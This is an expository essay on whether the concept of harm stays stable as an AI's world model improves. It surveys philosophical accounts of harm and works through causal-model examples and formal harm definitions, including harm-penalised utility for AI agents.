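# The stability of the concept of harm as an AI's model of the world improves

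## What does it mean for a concept of harm to stay stable while a world model improves?

Harm is a basic concept in ethics, medicine and law. Doctors who take the Hippocratic Oath swear to do none, and John Stuart Mill argued that a state may restrict someone's liberty only to prevent harm to others. The concept has also entered the rules for machines. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, found more than 25 mentions of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for Europe's AI Act. They argued that automated systems need a formal definition because they lack the informal understanding that guides people. (The argument fits the steering software of a car better than it fits a language model, which has learned from a great deal of human talk about harm.)

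To avoid harm, a system has to predict how its actions would affect people. It does this with a world model, which represents what exists, how it works and what would follow from each action. A refinement is any improvement to this model. The concept of harm is stable if "harm" keeps the same meaning as refinements accumulate.

Suppose a designer instructs a household robot not to harm the family, and a year later the robot has a far better model of the world and avoids different things. It may have learned that a cleaning fluid is toxic, as the designer would have wanted, or it may now interpret the instruction in a way the designer never intended. An observer watching the robot may not be able to tell which has happened.

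### Harm and its neighbours

As a working definition, to harm someone is to cause them to be worse off. *Harm and Causation* (Northcott, 2015) starts from nearly the same words. This definition leaves much open, above all the question "worse off than what?". The state used for comparison is called the baseline. Rival accounts of harm choose different baselines, and some use none. The word "harm" is also ambiguous. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh) points out that whether Bob is in a harmed state is a different question from whether Ann has harmed him, and that writers on the subject do not always distinguish the two.

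Being harmed is different from being in a bad state. Northcott, borrowing a case from the philosopher Matthew Hanser, imagines two people with equally dim vision, one who had good eyes until an accident and one who was blind until a surgeon gave her partial sight. Most people say that only the accident victim has been harmed, so harm depends on how someone came to be in a state as well as on the state itself. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, gives the converse case of a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars and suffers a small harm while remaining extremely well off. This case is more contested, and Seana Shiffrin, the philosopher who proposed it, thinks the billionaire suffers no harm.

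Harm also differs from wrongdoing. The billionaire was wronged if a thief took the thousand dollars but not if she dropped it in the street, and Rabenberg thinks she was harmed either way. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg observed that an earthquake or a plague can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, though in law the word usually applies only where a person has invaded someone's interests. A wrong can also be harmless, as in the stock example from legal philosophy of a man who lets himself into a stranger's house, naps in the bed and leaves no trace.

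Failing to benefit someone is harder to distinguish from harming them. Suppose a woman means to give her brother her old bicycle, but takes it for a last ride, finds she likes it and keeps it. Her brother is worse off than he would have been had she skipped the ride. Hardly anyone would say she harmed him, but she did if the working definition means "worse off than he would otherwise have been", which is one of the most natural ways to spell it out.

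### Four ways for a world model to improve

A model can improve by gaining variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a model of a gas grill in which the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. The model leaves out oxygen, on the assumption that there is enough. With oxygen added, it can also cover a grill in a sealed garage. New variables can also change which causes count as direct, because a cause is direct only relative to the variables in the model. If a modeller adds an intermediate step between a direct cause and its effect, the cause becomes indirect.

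A world model's probabilities can improve while its variables stay the same, as when a forecaster revises the chance of frost from 30% to 95%. Such a change affects how much harm to expect from an act before taking it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) treats that question separately from whether an act actually caused harm.

A world model can improve by covering a longer period. Northcott discusses another of Hanser's cases, the hero of the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*, who shattered his legs in an accident and then received bionic legs that let him run faster than ever. The accident harmed him in a model that ends that day, but benefited him in one that includes the following years. Northcott accepts both verdicts and compares them to those on an economic policy that raises output this year and lowers it the next.

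Finally, the model's basic entities can change. A model may begin with persons, illnesses and injuries and end with cells, brain states or things that have no everyday name. AI researchers call this an ontology shift. It strains the concept of harm more than new variables, probabilities or horizons do, because those changes keep the persons whose welfare the concept is about.

### What can happen to the concept

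In the mildest case, a concept keeps its meaning and people correct how they apply it. When assayers learned to tell pyrite from gold, they stopped counting some yellow lumps as gold, but the word still meant what it always had. A concept can also split, as "jade" did when nineteenth-century chemists found that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Or a concept can stop applying to anything, as "phlogiston" did once chemists had explained burning by oxygen.

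Judgments about what is harmful often change as evidence improves, even when the concept of harm does not. For centuries physicians bled patients in order to help them, until better evidence showed that bleeding mostly weakened the sick, and the practice came to be judged harmful. The evidence could count against bleeding only because "harm" still meant the same thing. So a corrected judgment is no sign of an unstable concept, and a system whose list of harmful acts never changed as it learned would be worse at following the instruction to avoid harm.

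A rough test for telling the cases apart is whether the old physicians, given all the new evidence, would have to accept the new verdict by their own standard. If so, the change was a correction. If they could accept every new fact and still reasonably withhold the verdict, something other than the facts has changed.

The bionic man case suggests how the concept of harm might split. Rabenberg reports a distinction by the philosopher Ben Bradley between events that have some harmful feature (*pro tanto* harms) and events that are harmful on balance (overall harms). The accident is a *pro tanto* harm to the bionic man but not an overall harm. While a model covers only the near future, the two senses will often agree, and nobody needs to say which one "avoid harm" meant, but they diverge when the model looks further ahead.

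In a passage that Beckers and colleagues quote, Bradley went further, calling the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposing to replace it with better-behaved notions. Alastair Norcross rejects plain statements of the form "this act harms her". As Eggleston reports his view in *Some Acts Really Harm*, one can properly say only that an act leads to a worse world for her than one alternative and a better world than another. Eggleston defends the plain statements, and *Harm as Negative Prudential Value* (2020) argues against dropping the concept from moral vocabulary. The parallel with phlogiston is loose. Bradley and Norcross argue from puzzles about definition, and neither claims that science has shown that nobody is ever worse off because of what others do. If they are right, the concept already had these problems before any world model improved.

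### A causal model of a cold flat

Most judgments about harm depend on what would have happened otherwise, and structural causal models give an exact way to compute this. Such a model consists of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and each of the others has an equation that determines its value from other variables in the model.

Take an agent that runs the heating in a block of flats. One evening it shuts a valve and a tenant loses her heat. That same night brings a frost that would have burst the pipe anyway. The model has three variables:

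- V is 1 if the agent shuts the valve and 0 if it does not.
- F is 1 if a frost comes that is hard enough to burst the pipe, and 0 if none comes.
- L is 1 if the tenant loses heat and 0 if she keeps it.

The model has one equation, L = V or F, which means the tenant loses heat (L) if the agent shuts the valve (V), the frost comes (F), or both. The agent sets V and the weather sets F, both from outside the model. On the night in question, V and F are both 1, so L = 1.

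An intervention on a variable sets its value directly, replacing its equation and leaving the model's other equations unchanged. Bringing an electric heater into the flat, for example, sets L to 0. V and F keep their values, because a warm room neither opens the valve nor stops the frost. Intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes.

A counterfactual is then a short calculation. To find out whether the tenant would have kept her heat if the agent had left the valve open, we set V to 0. F does not depend on V, so it stays at 1, and the equation gives L = (0 or 1) = 1. The tenant would still have lost her heat. On a night without frost, F is 0 and the equation gives L = (0 or 0) = 0, so she would have kept her heat if the agent had left the valve open.

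The but-for test counts one event as a cause of another only if the other would not have happened without it. On the frosty night the agent's action fails that test, though many people will still feel that the agent did something to the tenant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same equation for a story in which two children, Billy and Suzy, throw rocks that hit a window at the same instant. Either rock would have been enough to break the window, so the breakage depends on neither throw alone, yet each throw seems to be a cause. The valve story is slightly different because the agent cut off the heat before the frost could. A model with three variables can't represent that difference, and adding a fourth can change the verdict on the agent.

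The method also works when nobody knows whether the frost came. Suppose the thermometer failed and all anyone has is a forecast that gave a 30% chance of hard frost, whatever the agent did with the valve. The cold flat is no evidence about the frost, because with the valve shut it would have been cold in any weather. So there is a 30% chance that the tenant would have lost her heat anyway, and a 70% chance that the agent's act was necessary for the loss, which statisticians call the probability of necessity. If a better forecast puts the chance of frost at 95%, the probability of necessity drops to 5%. The answer nearly reverses, but only because the estimate of F improved, while the equation and the question stayed the same.

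### What records, trials and models can settle

Observation alone may not be enough to build such a model. Maintenance logs might show that flats lose heat more often on nights when someone has shut the valve. The shut valve could be causing the heat loss, but the logs would fit equally well if caretakers shut valves when they expect frost and the frost causes most of the loss.

A randomised trial separates the effect of the valves from the effect of the weather. If a coin toss decides which valves to shut, the weather has no influence on the valves, so a difference in lost heat between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the valves. But the result is an average over many flats. It doesn't show what would have happened in one flat on one night if its valve had been set differently, because no flat can have its valve open and shut at once.

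Richens and colleagues show that two treatments with the same survival rate can differ in the harm they do. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so a trial that only counted survivors would find no difference between them, however long it ran. But of every twenty patients the second treatment kills, ten would have lived if untreated, whereas everyone who dies after the first treatment would have died without it.

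The difference lies in the equations that describe how each patient's outcome depends on the treatment and on background conditions. The probability that an act was necessary for an outcome depends on what happens with the act and what happens without it. Both can't be observed in the same case, so Richens and colleagues conclude that outcome data cannot determine this probability without the causal model. Without that model, one can still compute an upper limit on the harm. More detailed evidence also helps. An autopsy might show that the drug stopped the patient's heart, which in effect adds a variable, but it would not show whether that patient would have survived the disease.

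### Facts and choices

Some inputs to the valve calculation were factual, such as whether the frost came and at what temperatures pipes burst, and better instruments can help us determine both. But the calculation also compared shutting the valve with leaving it open, and nothing in the model required that comparison. If shutting the valve is instead compared with shutting it and bringing the tenant an electric heater, she comes out worse off in any weather. Somebody also chose the variables and decided to count heat on one night rather than her comfort over the whole winter. What makes a model apt for a situation is a separate philosophical problem, which McDonald discusses in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*.

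Northcott holds that harm is always relative to a comparison of this kind, which the context of the question supplies. Once someone has specified the comparison, he writes, whether a person has suffered harm is "perfectly objective", or at least as objective as the counterfactuals involved. If he is right, better models will improve our judgments about what would have happened otherwise, but they won't settle which comparison to use. He could be wrong about either part. Moral theory might single out one comparison as correct, so that choosing it would be a discovery. Or there may be no fact about what would have happened otherwise, which would put even the part he calls objective in doubt. Which parts of a harm verdict are facts that a better model could reveal, and which are choices that someone has to make however good the model becomes?

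## What makes something a harm?

The most widely held theory of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person if and only if they would have been better off had it not occurred. The baseline is what would have happened without the event. This appears to be a matter of fact that a good enough world model could supply, with nothing left to choice.

Hanna (2016), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, states the account in terms of possible worlds. An event harms someone overall if and only if they fare better in the closest possible world without the event than they actually do as a result of it. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, and the closest is the one most like the actual world. Because the definition concerns overall harm, a vaccination that hurts a child's arm can still count as a benefit to her.

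One of the main attractions of the counterfactual account is that it explains how death can harm someone, even though a dead person doesn't seem to be in any state, good or bad. The account compares the whole life a person had with the one they would otherwise have had. If a woman dies in an accident at thirty and would otherwise have lived happily to eighty, the accident harmed her because it left her with a worse life. By the same reasoning, an early death can benefit someone who had only agony ahead.

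The counterfactual account also improves on comparing a person's state before and after an event. Norcross, whose argument Eggleston sets out, imagines a terminally ill patient whose suffering keeps growing. A doctor gives her the best treatment, which causes some suffering but less than she would have had without it. She is worse off after the treatment than before, but the doctor has plainly helped her, as the counterfactual account implies.

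### Preemption

The counterfactual account has a problem with cases where something else would have done the same damage anyway. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Bradley imagines that Batman drops dead of a heart attack and that a flaming cannonball hits his body a moment later. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so he would have been no better off, and on the counterfactual account the heart attack did not harm him. The cannonball did not harm him either, since he was already dead when it landed. Apparently nothing harmed Batman, even though he lost the rest of his life. Philosophers call this preemption, where one event causes an outcome that a second event would otherwise have caused.

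A coroner who knows only about the heart attack will conclude that it harmed Batman. If she accepts the counterfactual account, she has to withdraw that conclusion when she learns about the cannonball, even though she was right that the heart attack killed him.

Norcross gives a nastier case. Bobby Knight, a basketball coach with a famous temper, chokes a philosopher called Phil over an imagined slight. Knight would have dismembered Phil if he hadn't applied what he learned in anger-management classes, so on the counterfactual account the choking benefited Phil. Norcross points out that the more malevolent a person is, the more of their cruel acts will count as benefits, because they would otherwise have done something worse. Likewise, the more benevolent a person is, the more of their kind acts will count as harms. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*,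 describes someone who cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words. If he hadn't, he would have taken her out for a meal and cheered her up even more, so on the counterfactual account his kind words harmed her.

The counterfactual account of harm can therefore give worse answers as a world model improves. On this account, a stranger who sees Knight choke Phil, and assumes that Knight would otherwise have left him alone, will conclude that Knight harmed him. Someone who knows Knight well enough to expect that he would otherwise have done something worse has to conclude that the choking benefited Phil. But a witness who called the choking harmful can accept every fact about Knight's temper and still call it harmful. By the test used for the physicians who bled their patients, which separates corrections from changes of meaning, the new conclusion is not a correction. This suggests that the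 witness never meant by "harm" what the counterfactual account takes it to mean.

Defenders have tried several repairs. Hanna relies partly on the distinction between *pro tanto* and overall harm. The heart attack certainly harmed Batman in some respect, which may be what people mean when they insist that it harmed him. For free acts like Knight's, Hanna changes the baseline from what would have happened without this particular act to what would have happened had the agent not freely performed an act of that type, where the agent's fundamental intentions determine the type. Knight intended to hurt Phil, and without that intention he would presumably have left him alone, so on this baseline the choking harmed Phil.

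Immerman replies with a variation. Suppose Knight also has the delusion that hitting people with a baseball bat makes them better people, and that if he hadn't meant to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him this way and injured him worse. Hanna's revised account then implies that the choking did not harm Phil, so adding one fact about Knight again changes the verdict.

Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, holds that comparisons with what would have happened otherwise depend on context. When Knight chokes Phil, there may be no single way things would have gone without the choking. In most conversations, "if Knight hadn't choked Phil" brings to mind a world in which he leaves Phil alone, and the choking was harmful relative to that world. This gives the answer people want, but it makes the account less objective than it looked, because the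 baseline now depends on what the speakers have in mind, which further research into Knight can't determine.

Neil Feit keeps the counterfactual test but applies it to groups of events. Several events together harm a person if they are the smallest group such that the person would have been better off had none of them occurred. Batman would have lived without the heart attack and the cannonball, so the two together harmed him. This avoids the result, which Feit calls disastrous, that nothing harmful happened to Batman at all. But on this account the heart attack alone still did not harm him, and the cannonball is part of what harmed him even though it hit a corpse.

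The group also grows as we learn of more threats. If there was a second cannonball behind the first, then removing the heart attack and one cannonball would not have saved Batman, so the smallest group has three members. Knight's case is hard to treat this way because the dismemberment never took place, so there is no second attack to put in the group. Magnus Jedenheim-Edling proposed a new principle of plural harm in 2021. Critics see several problems with the approach, as the title of one paper, *Plural harm: plural problems*, suggests.

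The philosophers Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg examined several repairs in 2019 and concluded that the problem systematically recurs, even in theories modified to avoid it. They took this as a sign that the counterfactual account should be abandoned.

### Omission

The counterfactual account misses some harms in cases of preemption, and in cases of omission it counts harms where most people see none. In an example from Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs to give to Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him. Bradley finds that implausible, because merely failing to benefit someone is not harming them. The sister who kept her old bicycle is in the same position as Batman.

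Hanna answers that the account does not turn every failure to benefit into a harm. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it. Without that decision, Batman might have remained undecided or never had the idea, and Robin would still have no Batmobile. But Batman was actually going to give Robin the golf clubs, so Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin by changing his mind. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin, and did so only by getting Batman to change his mind. If the change of mind did not harm Robin, then neither did the Joker.

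Preventing a benefit can harm someone. If a thief steals the medicine that someone is bringing to a dying woman, and she dies without it, the theft harmed her. So the Joker may have harmed Robin even though he only prevented a benefit. Hanna thinks that Robin's loss is a harm, though a very small one. For those who disagree, he suggests setting a minimum, so that an event harms a person only if it makes things worse for them by at least a certain amount. Someone has to decide where to set the minimum, and knowing exactly how Robin feels about golf wouldn't settle it.

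Hanna also suggests that people resist his conclusion because they tend to call an act harmful when they think it wrong or ill-intentioned. The Joker has bad intentions, while Batman merely keeps his own property. This may be right, but Bradley, who also warns against letting moral judgments influence the concept of harm, still finds it implausible that Batman harmed Robin.

Klocksiem's treatment of omissions depends on how easily the better outcome could have come about. In his example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. People tend to see a harm if Jughead came close to getting the hat and it took an intervention to prevent it, and a failure to benefit if it would have taken an intervention for him to get it. Klocksiem assumes that Archie was never going to give the hat away. Hanna replies that this depends on why Archie kept it. If he is simply selfish, his intention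 to give it was shaky and he would probably have kept it anyway. But if he kept it because a fashion critic mocked it and made him worry that Jughead wouldn't like it, he might well have given it without the critic's influence.

More knowledge does help here, since whether Archie would have gone through with the gift depends on his psychology. But the answers are strange, because the firmer a person's generous intention was, the more clearly they do harm by dropping it, while someone who never had a generous thought harms nobody. De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm: The counterfactual comparative account, the omission and pre-emption problems, and well-being* that Hanna's defence fails, and that the omission and preemption problems come from the same defect in the counterfactual account.

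### Doing nothing, or doing well enough

Immerman's own proposal, the "worse than nothing" account, is that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. It starts from what Phil might say to Knight, that he would have been much better off if Knight had just left him in peace. The account gives the expected answers about the choking and the kind words, and learning more about Knight's temper or the friend's generosity doesn't change them.

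Immerman's account runs into trouble when an agent does two things at once. In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg (2025) imagine that Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. The song gives Brian some pleasure, but the kick hurts him more. Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him, so Immerman's account implies that the singing harmed him. If the kick were softer and the song nicer, the account would imply that the kick was harmless. The ordinary counterfactual account avoids both results, because without the song Brian would still have been kicked.

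Johansson and Risberg then try to save the account by revising it, but fail. One revision compares what happened with a world in which Alexander neither sings nor does anything instead of singing. But if he is determined to show off his multitasking and would refuse to kick unless he could also sing or talk, his singing still counts as harmful. Under another revision, whether an act is harmful depends on what would have happened if the agent had done only that act. Their counterexample is a woman who injects someone with two chemicals that cause enormous pleasure together but enormous pain separately. Each injection would count as a harm, although the person only ever feels pleasure.

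Norcross has a different objection to using inaction as the baseline. In his example, a scientist is about to torture a victim and hands an agent a panel of buttons numbered 0 to 99. If the agent presses nothing, the victim suffers the maximum. Button 99 reduces the suffering very slightly, and lower numbers reduce it more, down to 0, which prevents it entirely. She presses 99. Compared with doing nothing, she has helped the victim, but Norcross thinks that if any act harms, this one does. Eggleston disputes his view of the case.

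What would have happened to Phil if Knight had stood still is a factual question, but it is less clear what counts as doing nothing, and Immerman does not commit to a reading. For an agent that runs the heating in a block of flats, doing nothing could mean leaving every valve as it is or shutting down the controls. Somebody has to decide which, as the designers of formal definitions of harm for machines do when they specify a default action.

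In *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, Thieme keeps the counterfactual comparison and asks which acts to apply it to. Knight attacked Phil by choking him. If Knight had not choked Phil, he would have done something worse to him, but if he had not attacked Phil at all, he would have left him alone. So the same behaviour is a benefit when described as choking and a harm when described as an attack. Thieme thinks the mistake is treating every description as equally relevant.

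His rule for choosing divides the lives that the agent's available acts would give the person into two groups, those more similar to the best of these lives and those more similar to the worst. An act harms a person overall if it settles that they get a life from the lower group, and they would have had a better life otherwise. Thieme applies this to Arya, who can take a red drug that would cure her, a blue drug that would leave her with a life not worth living, or another blue drug that would leave her even worse off. She likes blue, and takes the first blue drug. Had she not taken it, she would have taken the other blue one, so on the ordinary counterfactual account the drug benefited her. On Thieme's account it harmed her, because both blue drugs lead to lives in the lower group and the cure was available.

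In Thieme's version of the Knight case, Jill punches Jack, a film star, which disfigures him and ruins his career. If she hadn't punched him, she would have shot him dead. Thieme groups Jack's life after the punch with the shooting, since both involve a brutal decline, and concludes that the punch harmed him. Not everyone would group them this way, because Jack still gets parts as a villain and might think his new life is closer to his old one than to being dead. Thieme admits that "close enough to the best" is vague.

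The grouping also depends on which options exist. Suppose three drugs would give a patient lives worth 100, 60 and 40 on some scale of lifetime welfare, and she takes the one worth 60. Her life is 40 points from the best and 20 from the worst, so it belongs to the lower group, and the drug harmed her. Now suppose it turns out that a fourth drug, worth 10, was also available. Her life is still 40 points from the best but 50 from the worst, so it moves to the upper group, and the drug benefited her, even though neither her life nor the drug she took has changed. (This example uses only lifetime welfare, which Thieme regards as the most important kind of similarity but not the only kind.) Learning more about the options can therefore change the baseline as well as the estimate of how the patient compares with it.

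Thieme has since argued in *Actualism and Joint Harm* (2025) that the leading accounts go wrong partly by holding fixed what else the agent would freely choose to do. Knight's temper determines the baseline only because those accounts take it as given, as they do his physical surroundings.

### Causes, losses and bad states

Other philosophers define harm by what an event causes, rather than by what would have happened without it. On this causal account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be in a state that is bad or worse for them. Batman's heart attack harmed him because it caused his death, even though the cannonball would otherwise have killed him. This works only if an event can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway, and *What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou, 2024) explicitly assumes that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false. Better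 knowledge of how Batman died will show what caused his death only if someone has a theory of causation that gets such cases right.

"Worse" still needs a baseline. In Northcott's version, causation is contrastive, meaning that one event rather than another causes one level of well-being rather than another. Knight harmed Phil by choking him rather than leaving him alone, and benefited him by choking him rather than dismembering him. Both statements are true, and no further fact about Knight would show which comparison is the right one.

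Zhou's version uses a historical baseline, comparing the person with how they were before. This works well on the standard cases. Phil was better off before Knight choked him, while Robin, who never had the golf clubs, is no worse off than before. This baseline also depends less on speculation than any other, because it lies in the past and a better model can only describe it more accurately. But someone still has to choose how far back to look. A convalescent who relapses may be worse off than last week and better off than last year. And if a thief steals the pills that would have ended a woman's constant pain, she is no worse off than before, though most people would say the thief harmed her. Rabenberg concludes that several accounts of harm fail, including the historical and counterfactual ones.

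According to the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, an action harms someone if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, whether or not they would otherwise have been worse off. This non-comparative approach has attracted attention mainly for its bearing on people who would not otherwise exist, but it also deals with preemption. On this view, Knight harmed Phil because he caused him pain and a crushed windpipe. Batman caused Robin none of the listed effects by keeping the golf clubs.

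If harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state, no baseline is needed, and further knowledge only has to settle what the act caused. Which states are bad is a question about value, however, and the answer may still depend on comparisons. A death is early only relative to some expected length of life. The view also has trouble with people who lose something and remain well off. A violinist whose injured hand is now only as nimble as most people's is not in a bad state by ordinary standards, yet the injury has surely harmed her.

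Shiffrin's non-comparative view identifies harm with conditions that put a person's life or experience sharply at odds with their will. She separates harm from mere worsening for a moral reason. In *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, Shiffrin (2012) observes that preventing and relieving harm seems to matter more than providing benefits, even greater ones. This would be hard to explain if harm were just a move down a scale on which benefit is a move up. Hanna answers that a theory of harm need not explain this by itself, and that theories of well-being, rights and desert may have to supply part of the explanation. He also suggests that some harms may matter less than people suppose.

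Hanser, who devised the case of the two people with dim vision, holds that harms are events people undergo, above all the loss of basic goods such as sight. The accident victim lost sight and the surgeon's patient gained some, which explains the difference between them. Losing something involves a comparison with having had it, so this account also uses a historical baseline. Doctors can establish that someone has lost a capacity, but whether that capacity is a basic good is again a question about value.

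Eli Pitcovski argues that, roughly, how much an event harms someone depends on how far it explains why they fare as badly as they do. The heart attack explains why Batman died when he did, and the cannonball does not. Better science usually produces better explanations, so this kind of account should improve along with a world model. But a request for an explanation often contains a comparison. The same facts answer two different questions, "Why did Batman die then, rather than live to old age?" and "Why did he die of a heart attack, rather than from a cannonball?"

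Thieme (2026), in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, argues that philosophers have missed what cases of preemption and overdetermination show, which is that harm depends on grounding. In overdetermination, two events both occur and each is enough for the outcome, as when Al Capone shoots a rival while setting off a bomb under him. Grounding is the relation that holds when one fact obtains in virtue of another, as a vase is fragile in virtue of how its molecules hang together. Phil is badly off in virtue of what has happened to his throat, whatever Knight would otherwise have done. Thieme argues that no version of the counterfactual account can meet this challenge, and he proposes a new account that gives grounding a role. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, depart from both the counterfactual and the causal accounts and analyse harm as a negative influence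 on a person's well-being.

### Giving up the plain verdict

Norcross draws a more sceptical conclusion from the failures. He considers three ways of reading "if the act hadn't been performed": the agent does nothing, the agent is absent, or the world is otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one. The button case counts against the first two readings, since the victim would have suffered the maximum either way, and Knight's case counts against the third. Norcross therefore proposes that an act harms a person if and only if it leaves them worse off than the appropriate alternative would have, and that the conversational context helps determine which alternative is appropriate.

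In Norcross's example, his father's will leaves him half the estate. Without a will he would have inherited all of it, but he has been such a bad son that he deserves none. It can be true to say that the will harmed him when people are talking about his plans for the whole inheritance, and that it benefited him when they are talking about his conduct as a son. Norcross is happy for people to keep using the word "harm" as long as they understand it as shorthand for a comparison.

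Eggleston objects that this would let a person truthfully say something very odd: "Yesterday, knowing all the facts, I called that act a harming, and what I said was true. But it was not a harming." A defender of Norcross can reply that the speaker has merely failed to mention a change of topic. Eggleston concedes that this is a fair point about politeness in conversation, but he does not think it removes the oddity. He also concedes that Knight's case is convincing against the closest-world reading. As part of his defence of plain statements of harm, he therefore argues at length that Norcross has misjudged the button pusher, who in his view benefited the victim.

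If Norcross is right, a complete world model would contain every fact about harm and would rank all the available acts by how well each would leave a given person. But there would be no fact about which alternative to compare an act with, so an instruction to avoid harm would be incomplete until someone specified one.

Bradley proposes replacing the concept of harm. He regards the counterfactual account as the best available, but thinks preemption and omission defeat it and sees no accepted alternative. A theorist can accept this proposal more easily than a doctor or a judge can. Eggleston points out that tort law and people's everyday dealings with one another depend on definite answers about whether a particular act harmed a particular person. Bradley could answer that these practices need some clear standard, and that several well-defined comparisons would serve them better than one unclear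 concept.

These disputes all assume that the counterfactual account at least gets ordinary harms right, but recent work challenges this too. Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, argues that the objections from special cases have limited force, and that the account fails in most standard cases because it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. A mugging illustrates how this could be. Without it the victim would probably have walked home with his wallet, but he might have stepped in front of a bus, and if he might have, it is hard to insist that he *would* have been better off. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, reach a similar conclusion from the role of chance in physics.

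A defender could claim only that the victim would very probably have been better off without the mugging, which is all most people mean anyway. But then the mugging would harm its victim only with some probability, even after everyone knew everything that had actually happened.

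## How has harm been defined formally for machines?

In 2022, two research groups published formal definitions of harm using structural causal models. Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual comparative account into a formula for how much harm an act does. Beckers and colleagues started from the causal account and defined whether an event does harm, leaving the amount to a second paper. Both groups measure welfare by utility, a number that is higher the better an outcome is for the person concerned. Both definitions also need a baseline, called the default, which the modeller has to supply.

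### Comparison with a default action

Richens and colleagues compare what the agent did with a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. Given the outcome, the harm is:

harm = sum over all y* of P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the outcome that occurred and U(y) is its utility. Each y* is an outcome the default action might have led to, and P(y*) is the probability that it would have, given everything known about the actual case. The "max" replaces negative numbers with zero, so a y* worse for the person than y adds nothing to the harm.

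Take the tenant whose heating agent shut the valve on a night with a 30% chance of a pipe-bursting frost. Let the default action be leaving the valve open, and let a warm flat be worth 1 and a cold one 0. There is a 70% chance that she would have stayed warm, so the harm is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If victims would only *probably* have been better off, the formula can still give an answer, because it treats harm as an expected loss. (Whether there is a fact behind such probabilities is a separate problem.)

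Benefit is the mirror image, with the two utilities swapped. To estimate harm before acting, an agent averages over the outcomes it expects. Richens and colleagues then prove that

expected utility of the act − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm.

In any single case, the difference between the two utilities is either a benefit or a harm, and averaging over the cases gives the theorem. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore do one more unit of harm whenever that brings even slightly more than one more unit of benefit.

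The two treatments described earlier show what this leaves out. The mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while the strong drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Richens and colleagues model each patient with three independent traits. Half of patients are robust (they would recover untreated), 40% are resistant to the mild drug, and 20% are allergic to the strong one.

A patient on the mild drug dies only if she is both resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the expected harm is 0. A patient on the strong drug dies if she is allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2, but half of the allergic patients are robust, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The same traits give the expected benefits:

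| | No treatment | Mild drug | Strong drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who recover only because of the drug (benefit) | – | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who die only because of the drug (harm) | – | 0% | 10% |

Both drugs raise the recovery rate by 30 points (30 − 0 and 40 − 10), as the theorem requires, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them.

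Richens and colleagues make an agent avoid harm by subtracting a penalty from its objective. The harm-penalised utility is V = U − λh, where h is the harm and λ (lambda) sets how averse to harm the agent is. An agent with λ = 1 requires two units of benefit for each unit of harm. It scores the mild drug at 0.8 and the strong drug at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so it prescribes the mild one.

Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the guaranteed $10, whatever the size of the penalty. It multiplies the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is large enough, because it treats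 ordinary market fluctuations as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never cancels, but its harm penalty λ has to reach about 12 before it chooses the guaranteed $10 over multiplying the investment by 20. With a smaller λ, the assistant is still "harm-averse" by definition, but it takes a gamble that could lose Alice thousands of dollars.

### Why scoring outcomes is not enough

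Richens and colleagues prove that designers cannot, in general, avoid counterfactuals by penalising whichever acts have proved harmful, for example by marking down every death after the strong drug. They call an objective "factual" if it scores only the circumstances, the act and the outcome. Most reward functions in machine learning are factual, including those learned from human feedback. They call an act "strictly harmful", or needlessly harmful, if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

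Their theorem assumes a default action and at least two others, where the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of any other. If the outcomes didn't overlap in this way, the agent could choose well without learning anything about them. The theorem also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the agent's choice and the outcome. Under these assumptions, for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make it possible for an agent pursuing that objective to choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains in the new conditions.

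The proof constructs two environments in which every act has the same outcome statistics, but one act does more harm in one environment than in the other. A factual objective ranks the acts identically in both, so its ranking must be wrong in at least one. In the two-drug example, the population could change so that the allergy affects only patients who would have died anyway, while the mild drug now kills some who would have recovered. If both recovery rates stay at 80%, the penalty on the strong drug now favours the mild drug, which is the more harmful one.

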